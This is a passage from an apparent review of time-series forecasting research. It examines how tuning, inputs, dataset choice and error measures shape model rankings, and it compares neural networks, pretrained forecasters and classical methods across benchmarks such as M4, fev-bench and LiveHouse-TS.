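Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tuned eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks. They found that slight changes to the set-up or the error measure could undo the apparent progress of newer models. The figures below come from the study's 2025 preprint, for which they trained more than 3,500 networks of five kinds: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer (also a Transformer).

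In the preprint, tuning reduced DLinear's error on the weather data by 15% at a horizon of 96 steps. The error was 0.168 after tuning and 0.198 with settings like those in several earlier papers, which used the same settings for every model, including a lookback of 96 steps, and reported an error of about 0.196. Researchers gave every model the same lookback to make the comparison fair, but Zeng and colleagues had already warned that DLinear underfits when the lookback is shorter than 336 steps.

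Rankings also depend on which models are compared. iTransformer did best in the preprint's main comparison, so TimeXer could have ranked first if iTransformer had been left out. Papers on recent winners often omit N-BEATS, an older feed-forward network that finished in the top three of one large benchmark. Another benchmark's conclusion that linear models suit data without clear patterns came from an analysis that excluded PatchTST.

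To show how easily a new model can look like a winner, the preprint adds one of its own. iPatch combines iTransformer's attention between channels with attention between stretches of time, as in PatchTST. These are the averages over the 14 datasets:

| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer | iPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.797 | 0.738 | **0.570** | 2,408 | 0.712 | 0.604 |
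| Mean absolute error | 0.494 | 0.476 | **0.426** | 2.675 | 0.470 | 0.431 |
| Average rank | 3.71 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.43 | **3.07** |

iTransformer has the lowest average error, yet by rank it shares last place with DLinear. TimeMixer is in the middle by rank, but its average squared error is 3,000 times the next highest, so it must have failed badly on at least one dataset. A paper on iPatch could report the ranks and claim a win.

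The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. For $k$ models on $N$ datasets, with average ranks $\bar{R}_j$, it calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar{R}_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Six equally good models would each have an average rank of about 3.5. The test statistic for differences between the average ranks in the table is 1.14, and equally good models would produce a value at least this large 95% of the time. So these ranks give no evidence that any of the six models is better than the others.

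That does not show that the models are equally good. The preprint also compares the models in pairs by counting wins, and treats 11 wins out of 14 as significant. A model that is better on 70% of all datasets would reach 11 wins only 36% of the time. Only iPatch against iTransformer reached that threshold, and this is not strong evidence of a difference, because two equal models would produce a split at least this uneven 5.7% of the time and the preprint tested 15 pairs.

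### Parameters and inputs that papers seldom mention

Moretti and colleagues argue that fair tuning would not resolve the disagreement, because networks also differ in ways unrelated to their architecture. They trained networks on the weather, electricity and traffic data and on the output of 137 solar power plants, with three random starts for each result. The first experiment added or removed the parameters specific to each series, which make a global model a hybrid. The table gives the error without these parameters, then the error with them. The plain Transformer is the team's own reference version, and the forecast horizon is 96 steps.

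| Network | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.151 → 0.136 | 0.177 → 0.153 | 0.392 → 0.417 | 0.205 → 0.196 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 → 0.141 | 0.164 → 0.154 | 0.512 → 0.540 | 0.166 → 0.177 |
| TimeMixer | 0.180 → 0.151 | 0.178 → 0.164 | 0.463 → 0.464 | 0.367 → 0.366 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 → 0.139 | 0.170 → 0.154 | 0.409 → 0.435 | 0.197 → 0.189 |

The extra parameters helped every network on the electricity and weather data but none on the traffic data. The 862 road sensors probably behave so much alike that separate parameters for each one mostly fit noise.

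These parameters can reverse a ranking. TimeMixer was published with them and iTransformer without them. The published version of TimeMixer has a lower error on the electricity data than that of iTransformer (0.151 against 0.154). But iTransformer has the lower error when both networks have the parameters (0.139 against 0.151) and when neither does (0.154 against 0.180). The same reversal occurs on the weather data.

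Adding a few parameters for each channel did not improve DLinear's forecasts on the weather data; the error was 0.196 without them and 0.198 with them. Using entirely separate weights for each channel reduced the error to 0.161.

The second experiment added or removed calendar inputs, such as the time of day. iTransformer uses them in its original form, while PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer do not. The error without calendar inputs again comes first:

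| Network | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.155 → 0.136 | 0.161 → 0.153 | 0.479 → 0.417 | 0.206 → 0.196 |
| PatchTST | 0.134 → 0.128 | 0.180 → 0.174 | 0.383 → 0.355 | 0.225 → 0.196 |
| Crossformer | 0.141 → 0.139 | 0.154 → 0.154 | 0.540 → 0.548 | 0.177 → 0.176 |
| iTransformer | 0.167 → 0.154 | 0.176 → 0.170 | 0.444 → 0.409 | 0.221 → 0.197 |
| DLinear | 0.195 → 0.193 | 0.196 → 0.199 | 0.648 → 0.609 | 0.285 → 0.246 |

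The calendar inputs lowered the error in 17 of 20 cases. On the solar data, the original iTransformer, which receives these inputs, has an error of 0.197, 12% lower than the original PatchTST's 0.225. When PatchTST also receives them, its error falls to 0.196 and iTransformer no longer has an advantage. This gain makes sense because the lookback of 96 ten-minute steps covers only 16 hours, so the network cannot copy the value from the same time the previous day. Knowing the time of day helps it place sunrise and sunset.

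### The same inputs for every network

Moretti and colleagues then gave all the networks calendar inputs and parameters specific to each series, and tuned each one. They compared three published models with reference networks made of standard parts. The lookback was 336 steps, or 96 for the solar data, and the horizon was again 96. These are the squared errors:

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
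|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same weights for all series | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.410 | 0.222 |
| Linear, separate weights for each series | 0.134 | **0.144** | 0.426 | 0.223 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| Feed-forward (MLP) | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Gated recurrent | 0.147 | 0.149 | 0.390 | 0.200 |
| TCN | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.364 | 0.193 |
| Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |
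| Transformer with attention at several time scales | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.365 | **0.189** |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| PatchTST | **0.125** | 0.148 | **0.345** | 0.197 |

On the weather data, a local linear model has the lowest squared error at the shortest horizon, where the nonlinear networks are practically tied, and at the three longer ones. Moretti and colleagues suggest that each of the 21 channels benefits from its own weights because the channels measure different quantities. Consistent with this, using separate weights cut the linear model's error from 0.174 to 0.144. But the ranking depends on the error measure, since the local linear model has a higher mean absolute error (0.209) than PatchTST (0.195) and all the other nonlinear networks.

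The architecture still makes some difference. PatchTST had the lowest error on the electricity data at all four horizons, usually by 2 or 3%, which is more than the variation between random starts. It took about 25% longer per training batch than the feed-forward network and used more than twice the memory. But its 5% lead on the traffic data did not last. At a horizon of 192 steps, its error was 0.384 and the plain Transformer's was 0.374.

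The result for the recurrent network is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures. In the main comparison, its error on the electricity data at 96 steps is 0.147, the highest of the ten models. The table of longer horizons gives 0.127 for the same 96 steps, which would rank it second. At 192 steps it again has the highest error, 0.167, so the first figure seems more plausible. The difference between the two figures is five times the gap between PatchTST and the plain Transformer.

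Moretti and colleagues also replaced iTransformer's attention between channels with a feed-forward layer that handles each channel separately. At a lookback and horizon of 96, the error hardly changed on the electricity data (0.148 with attention, 0.149 without), the weather data (0.171 for both) or the traffic data (0.393 with, 0.390 without). On the solar data, removing attention reduced the error from 0.208 to 0.194. Across three lookbacks, four horizons and four datasets, the version without attention had the lower error in 35 of 48 cases and the higher error in 10. Attention helped most at the longest lookback, 720 steps, but even there it gave the lower error in only 5 of 16 cases.

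iTransformer is named for this layer, but its accuracy on these datasets must come from other parts of the network. Attention between channels may still help on other data. Abdelmalak and colleagues found that joining channels helped mostly on simulated systems whose variables interact strongly, and these four datasets are not of that kind.

### A favourable set of datasets

Moretti and colleagues compared networks that combine channels, and Crossformer had the lowest error on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the traffic data, its error was 0.527, against 0.389 for their own network, which uses attention at several time scales and between channels. Crossformer therefore has the higher average error of the two over all four datasets (0.250 against 0.218), but the lower average when the traffic data are left out (0.157 against 0.161).

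In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can change which method ranks first. They ranked 13 methods, seven classical and six neural networks, by sMAPE on 13 datasets, then looked for the subsets of datasets on which each method ranked highest. With four datasets, which they describe as the usual number, 46% of the methods (six of 13) could rank first on some subset, and 77% could rank in the top three. With three datasets, 54% could rank first. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

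The rankings of networks were especially sensitive to the choice of datasets. Informer and the TCN each ranked anywhere from first to last on single datasets. Informer could still rank first across a suitable choice of five datasets, and the TCN across six. Exponential smoothing and NHITS, a feed-forward network, had the best median ranks, and the rank of exponential smoothing varied less.

The 46% is an upper limit on the effect of selecting datasets, because it applies only if someone tries every subset and reports the best one. It is not an estimate of how many published wins are false. Roque and colleagues also count accidental choices as cherry-picking, and a researcher who picks four datasets to save computing time will usually not pick the four that make their model look best.

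Seven of the 13 methods could not come first on any set of four datasets. If all 13 were equally good and their ranks were random, nearly every one could come first on some set, so the differences between methods are partly real. The datasets are also less varied than one would expect from their number, because several are monthly, quarterly and yearly parts of the same competition.

### Testing components in combination

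Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Models*, break forecasting networks into parts and test the parts in new combinations. Their benchmark, TSCOMP, covers 11 design choices with 49 options in total. The choices include how to normalise the series, how to form tokens, which type of network to use and which loss to train on. In theory, the options allow more than a million combinations, but some are impossible. For example, iTransformer's tokens don't work with a channel-independent design.

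To keep the number manageable, Liang and colleagues chose combinations that together contain every valid *pair* of options. With three choices of two options each, for example, there are eight combinations, but four are enough to include every pair:

| Combination | Normalisation | Token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | step | squared |
| 2 | yes | patch | absolute |
| 3 | no | step | absolute |
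| 4 | no | patch | squared |

Each option appears equally often with every option of the other two choices, so comparing rows 1 and 2 with rows 3 and 4 gives the average effect of normalisation. For the full benchmark, a search reduced the combinations to about 136 for each horizon. Liang and colleagues tested them on 13 datasets, and the collected results comprise more than 20,000 evaluations. They put the errors on a common scale across datasets and horizons, then calculated how much of the variation each choice explains:

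| Design choice | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | 63.0% |
| Channel-independent or channel-dependent | 11.1% |
| Type of token | 7.1% |
| Loss function | 5.4% |
| Splitting into trend and season | 3.2% |
| Attention between features | 3.2% |
| Retrieving similar past windows | 2.1% |
| Length of the lookback | 1.6% |
| Mixing several time scales | 0.4% |
| Calendar inputs | 0.1% |

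Liang and colleagues attribute 8.0% to network architecture as a whole. Attention and retrieval account for most of that, which leaves about 2.7% for the type of network, such as recurrent, feed-forward or Transformer.

The 63% is a share of the variation that choices at the four pipeline stages explain, not of the total variation. It also depends on which options were tested. One was no normalisation, which did very badly. Compared with it, RevIN lowered the error by 1.18 standardised units and a closely related method by 1.16, a difference of only 0.02 between the two methods. Leading networks such as PatchTST and iTransformer already normalise each window, so normalisation cannot explain much of the disagreement over how to rank them.

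The low share for calendar inputs is compatible with the clear gains that Moretti and colleagues found from them. A gain of 7% is small next to the damage from leaving out normalisation, so it accounts for little of the total. Several of the 13 datasets also contain daily, weekly or monthly records, such as exchange rates, influenza cases and economic indicators, where the time of day cannot help.

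Some findings on single components are more useful. Splitting the series into trend and seasonal parts raised the error on average, although DLinear and TimeMixer both do this. Training on absolute error or the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does, gave a lower squared error than training on squared error. Recurrent networks gained more than average from forecasting each channel separately, and they did best with the shortest lookback, 48 steps. The xLSTM did no better than the much older GRU.

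The advice on matching components to data rests on less evidence. Channel-independent designs did relatively worse on the three datasets with the most strongly correlated channels than on the three with the most weakly correlated ones. The reported probability of a chance result is below 0.1%, but that figure treats many runs on only six datasets as separate evidence. In their preprint, Brigato and colleagues compared PatchTST with iTransformer on 14 datasets and found no link between how correlated the channels were and which network did better.

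### Three proposed remedies

Brigato and colleagues want standard tests with equal tuning and statistical checks, and Roque and colleagues want more datasets. Every other remedy also depends on equal tuning, because a comparison is of little use if only one model is well tuned. But equal tuning is hard to define. Using the same lookback for all models put DLinear at a disadvantage, and trying the same number of configurations for each model favours a network with few hyperparameters. More datasets help only if the models perform differently on them, and in the preprint the models differed substantially on just two of the 14 datasets.

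Better tests alone would not show why one network beat another. If only one of them has calendar inputs, testing on a hundred datasets will measure the combined effect of inputs and architecture very precisely but will not separate the two.

Supporters of competitions between whole models reply that a field can make progress without knowing why one model beats another. Competitions drove advances in image recognition and in predicting the shapes of proteins, and the M competitions have done something similar for forecasting. The organisers hold back the test data, and every team has a reason to tune its own model well, so competitions avoid two of the biggest weaknesses of published comparisons. They are the right kind of test for a grid operator who only needs the most accurate forecast.

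A contest between whole models is a poor guide to designing the next network. Someone who copied only the LSTM from Smyl's winning M4 entry, for example, could easily have missed what made the entry win. Moretti and colleagues call reliance on such contests "extremely brittle" for this reason, though they accept that some designs are hard to separate into parts.

One remedy is to change one part at a time and keep everything else fixed. TSCOMP does this, as does *TIMERECIPE* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 100 combinations of modules and over 10,000 experiments. But the effect of a part depends on the rest of the network and on the data. Parameters specific to each series improve forecasts on electricity data and worsen them on traffic data, and in TSCOMP, squared-error training did badly without normalisation. The average effect of a part may therefore be wrong for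 the network someone wants to build.

A benchmark of components also has to leave some out. TIMERECIPE omits Crossformer's design because its attention over time and its attention between channels are too closely linked to separate. It also keeps the final linear layer fixed, on the grounds that few researchers are interested in it, yet the PatchTST experiments described earlier suggest that this layer does much of the forecasting.

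Both component benchmarks also report combinations that beat leading models. Picking the best of 100 combinations by its test error would make such a claim unreliable. TSCOMP avoids this by picking its combinations with a predictor trained on results from other datasets. It then averages the forecasts of its top five choices and has the lowest error in 10 of 14 comparisons with seven recent networks. Averaging five networks usually lowers the error by itself, so the comparison doesn't show that the chosen components are better.

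The evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims. If it claims only more accurate forecasts, a comparison with well-tuned rivals on a broad set of data is enough. If it attributes the improvement to a new layer, the authors should also replace that layer with a simple one, tune the network again and report the errors of both versions. The test on iTransformer shows how much this comparison can reveal with only a few extra training runs.

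Moretti and colleagues also propose that every paper include a "forecasting model card", a short form listing the lookback, the scaling, the calendar inputs, the parameters specific to each series and the computing resources each module uses. Readers could then see, without searching the code, that TimeMixer and iTransformer differ in more than their layers, although the card would not make a comparison fair.

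## When neural networks beat simpler methods

The previous section mostly compared networks with each other. This one compares them with exponential smoothing, regression and boosted trees. The answer to whether any network is worth using instead of these methods has changed several times since 2018.

### From the M4 competition to linear models

In the 2018 M4 competition, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Smyl's hybrid won with an average sMAPE of 11.4%, compared with 12.6% for a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat that plain average, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

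About 95% of the M4 series were yearly, quarterly or monthly, so a network fitted to one series had very little data to learn from. A year later N-BEATS, a feed-forward network trained on many of the series together, beat Smyl's entry by 3% on the competition's combined measure. N-BEATS used no exponential smoothing, so the poor results of 2018 had more to do with how people trained networks than with the networks themselves.

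The M5 competition of 2020 used daily sales of 30,490 product-and-store combinations at Walmart, along with prices and calendar events. The winner averaged boosted-tree models, and its error was 22% below that of the organisers' best exponential smoothing benchmark. An average of 43 LSTM networks came third. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the benchmark.

In a 2019 study, Hewamalage and colleagues trained global recurrent networks on six collections of series and compared them with automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA models fitted to each series. The networks were competitive in many cases but not reliably better. They could learn the seasonal cycle without preprocessing when the series in a collection had similar cycles. Otherwise, removing the cycle first worked better.

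Zeng and colleagues then questioned the Transformers that had come to dominate long-horizon forecasting. On the electricity data, with a horizon of 96, DLinear had a squared error of 0.140, compared with 0.193 for FEDformer, the strongest Transformer in their comparison. On ETTh1 the two were practically tied (0.375 and 0.376). DLinear had a lookback of 336 steps and the Transformers only 96, but Zeng and colleagues found that these Transformers gained little or nothing from a longer lookback.

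"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" tested how shuffling the input time steps affected three Transformers and a linear model. On ETTh1, error rose by 81% for the linear model, 73% for FEDformer and 57% for Autoformer. The test is often cited as proof that Transformers ignore the order of time steps, but on ETTh1 that is true only of Informer. On the exchange rates, shuffling hardly affected any of the three Transformers, while the linear model's error rose by 27%. The last value is by far the most useful one in that dataset, and the Transformers evidently made no special use of it.

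These results do not hold for later networks. When Moretti and colleagues tuned PatchTST and DLinear and gave them the same inputs, PatchTST's error on the electricity data was 11% lower.

### How far tuning takes a linear model

Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, argue that careful preparation of the data can close most of the gap between linear models and large networks. They use ridge regression, which is a linear regression on lags with a penalty on large weights. If $X$ has one row for each training window and $y$ holds the values to be forecast, the weights are

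$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula gives the exact answer in one calculation, so trying many settings is cheap. Toner and Darlow had already recommended exact solutions over gradient descent for linear forecasters.

Huang and colleagues searched over the lookback, normalisation, penalty and data-augmentation method on eight standard datasets. The tuned models beat earlier linear forecasters at most combinations of dataset and horizon. On six of the eight datasets, they also beat the Transformers, feed-forward networks and convolutional networks in the comparison.

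The best lookback can shrink as the forecast horizon grows, although forecasters usually assume it should grow too. Huang and colleagues fitted the relation $\text{lookback} \propto H^{a}$, where $H$ is the horizon, and found exponents from 0.46 on ETTm2 to −0.19 on the exchange-rate and traffic data. Going from a horizon of 96 to one of 720 would multiply the best lookback by about 2.5 on ETTm2 but shrink it by about a third on the traffic data.

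The search also almost always selected normalisation by only the most recent part of the lookback. This is a compromise between RevIN's mean of the whole window and NLinear's last value. In the earlier example, where demand jumps from 100 to 150, the mean of the last 24 hours would already be 150 a day after the jump. This mean would also be less sensitive than the last value to a single odd measurement.

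Series from the same dataset often needed different settings. Sharing all weights worked best on some datasets, fitting each series separately worked best on others, and something in between worked best on others still.

The ridge models' errors include 0.130 on electricity and 0.379 on traffic. If these are for the shortest horizon, as their size suggests, they are higher than the 0.125 and 0.345 that Moretti and colleagues reported for PatchTST with calendar inputs and parameters specific to each series. Tuned linear models are therefore very hard to beat on these datasets, but a good network can do it. The eight datasets also favour regression because most contain long records with strong, regular cycles. Results on them are weak evidence about short records, such as a shop's weekly sales over two years.

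### Twenty-one forecasters on a hundred tasks

The fev-bench collection by Shchur and colleagues covers more kinds of data. Its 100 tasks come from 96 datasets: 26 on energy, 20 on retail, 20 on monitoring computer systems, and the rest on economics, health, transport and nature. The series range from yearly tourism figures, with a median length of 21 values, to electricity records with more than 150,000.

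Shchur and colleagues tested nine pretrained forecasters, five models trained on each task and seven classical or naive methods. Three of the task-trained models are neural networks: DeepAR, PatchTST and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which combines an LSTM with attention. The other two, CatBoost and LightGBM, are boosted trees. The statistical ensemble in the table combines several automatic classical models. Skill scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

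| Forecaster | Type | Skill, quantile forecasts | Skill, point forecasts | Median seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | **47.3%** | **35.5%** | 0.8 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 42.6% | 30.0% | 0.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 42.2% | 30.2% | 1.9 |
| Sundial | Pretrained | 33.4% | 24.7% | 8.0 |
| TFT | Task-trained network | 32.2% | 20.5% | 828.8 |
| PatchTST | Task-trained network | 30.1% | 18.4% | 663.6 |
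| DeepAR | Task-trained network | 29.1% | 17.5% | 1,113.5 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 23.0% | 23.7% | 29.5 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 21.0% | 21.7% | 3.0 |
| AutoARIMA | Classical | 21.3% | 11.6% | 20.1 |
| Statistical ensemble | Classical | 20.7% | 16.4% | 146.9 |
| AutoETS | Classical | −26.8% | 2.3% | 3.5 |

Even Sundial, which has the lowest skill of the nine pretrained forecasters, beats every task-trained and classical method on both measures. DeepAR, an LSTM, is well behind TiRex, which is also recurrent. The gap probably comes more from their training data than from recurrence.

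The case for networks trained on a single task is much weaker. TFT's quantile error is 12% lower than CatBoost's, but its point error is 4% higher. If a forecaster needs only one number per step, boosted trees are the better choice on average, and they take far less time to train. The statistical ensemble also has a higher win rate for point forecasts (48%) than TFT (46%), PatchTST (41%) or DeepAR (39%). The ensemble's skill score is lower than theirs, so it must win many tasks by small margins and lose others badly.

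The rankings probably differ in part because the three networks learn a whole distribution during training, while CatBoost ran recursively, which makes the uncertainty of later steps harder to estimate. The two measures diverge widely for AutoETS, whose point forecasts are slightly better than the seasonal naive ones but whose quantiles are much worse.

Some choices in the test put the classical methods at a disadvantage. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave them only the latest 1,000 values and capped the seasonal period at 200 steps. Chronos-2 could use up to 8,192 past values. The cap is too short for a daily cycle in five-minute data, which has 288 steps, and 13 of the 100 tasks use one-minute or five-minute data.

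When a model crashed or ran out of time on a task, it was given the seasonal naive forecast's score for that task. The statistical ensemble exceeded the six-hour limit on four tasks, and DeepAR's training broke down on three. These substitutions hardly affect the comparison, since leaving out the ensemble's four failures would raise its quantile skill only from 20.7% to about 21.5%. The networks also used the seasonal naive forecast for test dates with too little earlier data to train on.

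Differences in the models' inputs matter more. Among the pretrained forecasters, only Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS used covariates, and Shchur and colleagues do not say whether the task-trained models received any. Based on their separate test of covariates on 42 tasks, removing covariates would lower Chronos-2's overall quantile skill from 47.3% to about 44.8%. It would still lead TiRex, but by roughly half as much.

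Most of the benchmark's authors worked at Amazon, which developed Chronos-2. But TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 come from other organisations and also beat every task-trained and classical method. Contamination does not seem to explain the result either, since the ranking stayed the same when Shchur and colleagues dropped the ten tasks with reported overlap. (They left Moirai-2.0 out of that check because it had too many.)

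Boosted trees with better features can close part of the gap with neural networks. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that account for interventions, started with simple regressions that predicted each value from the covariates at the same step. These regressions could not use recent values of the target, because most of those are unknown at forecast time. The tuned versions calculate all features relative to the forecast origin, so they can use the last known values at every step of the horizon.

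This and a little other tuning raised the regressions' skill by 7 to 9 points. XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, then matched Chronos-2 but still scored well below TimesFM-3 and several other recent forecasters, including large language models. A comparison with untuned trees therefore exaggerates the advantage of pretraining, but the newest pretrained forecasters also beat tuned trees.

### A live test with a surprising ranking

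*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pretrained forecasters and four classical methods on newly arriving data. The main results cover June 2026 and ten datasets, including the Bitcoin price, air pollution in Shanghai, the flow of the Potomac River and visits to a Wikipedia article. Seven more datasets had gaps. The table gives average ranks among the twelve methods, by root mean squared error and by CRPS.

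| Forecaster | Rank, squared error | Rank, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | **3.30** | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | **2.30** |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.00 | 9.45 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |

Pretrained forecasters mostly did better than classical ones, but the CRPS ranking reverses the usual order. Chronos-2, which leads on fev-bench, GIFT-Eval and TIME, is in the lower half here. Toto has the worst point forecasts of the twelve methods but nearly the best distributions. Wen and colleagues conclude that the leaders on fixed benchmarks forecast changing data poorly and give badly calibrated ranges.

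The detailed results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that two groups of models were scored differently. On the Bitcoin price, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS both have an average percentage error of 1.0%, but their CRPS values are 0.112 and 0.010. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and all four classical methods have values between 0.099 and 0.136, while the other five pretrained forecasters have values between 0.008 and 0.018. Very wide forecast ranges could raise one model's CRPS this much, but seven such different methods are unlikely to share that fault. Wen and colleagues describe the CRPS once as a weighted quantile loss and once as a score on normalised series, so the two groups may be on different scales.

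The two groups may not even have been tested on the same dates. For the temperature at San Francisco airport, the standard deviation of the squared error across test rounds is 25.7 to 27.4 for the same seven methods and 0.7 to 3.9 for the other five. The first group's test dates seem to include at least one period that was very difficult to forecast and that the second group's do not.

Comparisons within the first group are safer. By squared error, Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM each beat all four classical methods on eight of the ten datasets. ARIMA did best in the group on the other two, wave height and San Francisco temperature. The networks' advantage is smaller by CRPS. On four datasets, at least one classical method beat all three networks, although a forecaster would not have known in advance which classical method to pick.

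The benchmark's later rankings don't repeat the June reversal either. Over the four weeks from 29 June to 26 July, the lead in CRPS alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. In the latest overall snapshot, which compares each pair of models only on forecasts both made, Chronos-2 has the highest CRPS win rate at 63%, followed by TiRex at 62% and Moirai-2.0 at 55%.

Other work on calibration also gives little reason to expect such a reversal. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper by Coen Adler and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR conference, found that five pretrained forecasters were consistently better calibrated than the baselines, with no general tendency towards ranges that were too narrow or too wide. The study used existing datasets, so it cannot rule out calibration problems on new data, but the June figures are not good evidence of them.

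### A preregistered test on Nordic electricity

In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) fixed the design and analysis code before making any forecast with a pretrained model. This prevents a researcher from trying several error measures and reporting the most flattering one. The task was to forecast carbon intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, for the next 96 hours in nine zones of Norway and Sweden.

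The baselines were a seasonal ARIMA model and boosted trees from an existing program, with their settings unchanged. The pretrained forecasters were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026. No model received covariates.

On 361 forecast dates in 2025, all three pretrained forecasters had a lower average percentage error than both baselines, by 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points. Each also beat the ARIMA model in all nine zones. Since Mistral does not disclose Timestral's training data, Nicolaysen added a second test on dates after the model's release. The improvement was similar, at 0.73 to 1.33 points.

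But the second test had only 14 forecast dates, and Nicolaysen had calculated beforehand that it could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more. The study therefore reports this result as undetermined. The forecasts also overlap, so the 14 dates cover just 17 days, or about four separate 96-hour periods. On the same dates, the pretrained forecasters' CRPS was 21% to 24% lower than the ARIMA model's. Part of that gap may come from the ARIMA ranges, which Nicolaysen derived from a normal distribution.

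The baselines could have been stronger. For the 2025 test, their training data ended in December 2023, and the ARIMA model used the same lags in every zone and had no weekly cycle. At each forecast date, the ARIMA model could use the latest 45 days, whereas the pretrained forecasters received the latest 8,192 hours, or about 341 days. The result supports replacing these particular baselines, but a regression refitted every month with daily and weekly lags might have come closer to the pretrained forecasters' accuracy.

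Model size made little difference in this test. The smaller Timestral, with 5 million parameters, had a CRPS of 1.11 on the later dates, and Chronos-2, with 120 million, had 1.12.

### Simple patterns that pretrained forecasters miss

High average accuracy on real data can hide failures on very simple series. Ghoroghchian and colleagues built SimpleTimeBench, which generates 28 kinds of series, such as straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and random walks. They tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on it without further training.

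Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai all forecast exponential growth poorly, though a classical forecaster can handle it by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line. Their forecasts generally moved too little and were biased towards the historical average. On trends and cycles, the actual series moved about 1.9 times as much as the forecasts from Chronos-2 and Toto, and about 2.2 times as much as Moirai's. Conservative forecasts are often sensible, because real growth rarely stays exponential for long, but they are wrong when a series follows its pattern exactly.

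Further training on exponential series more than halved Chronos-2's percentage error on them, so its architecture and normalisation can represent such growth, even though it had not learned to do so in its original training. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained the model on all the rules together, the median improvement was less than 5%. They see this as a sign that the architecture cannot learn all the patterns at once, but concede that longer training or a different method might help.

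Chronos-2 also made poor use of leading indicators. Besides the two gauges on the Delaware River, Ghoroghchian and colleagues used Nvidia's share price and gave the models the future price as an extra channel. No investor has the future price, so this only tests whether a model can use a channel that contains the answer. The extra channel cut DLinear's scaled error from 11.29 to 4.29, with a few minutes of training on an ordinary processor. It cut Chronos-2's error only from 10.56 to 9.90.

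A small model trained on the task learns the exact delay between two series from hundreds of examples, whereas a pretrained model has to recognise that delay from one lookback window. When a practitioner knows that one series leads another, a regression with the right lags is therefore worth testing even against the best pretrained model.

### Chaos without noise

Simulated chaotic systems are the opposite case, where simple methods fail and networks can do extremely well. The logistic map is a one-line example:

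$$y_{t+1} = 4\,y_t\,(1-y_t)$$

Starting from 0.3, the logistic map $y_{t+1} = 4y_t(1 - y_t)$ gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and so on, always between 0 and 1. Each value exactly determines the next, but the two are uncorrelated over the long run because $y_t$ and $1 - y_t$ lead to the same result. A linear regression on the last value can therefore do no better than forecasting the average. A small network can learn the curve and forecast the next step almost perfectly.

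William Gilpin compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023). With plenty of data, large general-purpose networks did best, and some of their forecasts stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. With less data, methods with built-in knowledge of dynamical systems kept an advantage.

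After 24 Lyapunov times, an initial error has grown about 26 billion times. A forecast that long is possible only because simulated data have no measurement noise. In the logistic map, an error doubles at each step on average, so a reading off by 0.001 makes the forecast useless after about ten steps. Data on electricity demand and retail sales contain far more noise than that. Success on chaotic systems shows that networks can learn complicated rules from clean data, but few forecasters outside the laboratory have such data.

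### Related data, noise, covariates, horizon and run time

**Related data** matters most for a network trained from scratch. LSTMs did well on river flow because they could train on hundreds of rivers together. The effect also appears in the fev-bench results when each sampling frequency counts equally, which gives more weight to the short monthly, quarterly and yearly series. TFT's win rate for quantile forecasts then falls from 51% to 46%, while the statistical ensemble's rises from 46% to 53%.

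Pretrained forecasters largely remove this condition. When frequencies are weighted equally, Chronos-2 still has a skill score of 44%, compared with 23% for the statistical ensemble. For a single short series, it therefore makes sense to try a pretrained forecaster and a classical method, but rarely to train a new network.

**Noise and horizon** limit what any method can gain, and the choice of baseline can make the effect of the horizon look very different. Suppose each value is $\rho$ times the previous one plus noise, and the series has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected squared errors at step $h$ are:

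| Forecast | Squared error | $\rho = 0.9$, $h = 1$ | $\rho = 0.9$, $h = 24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
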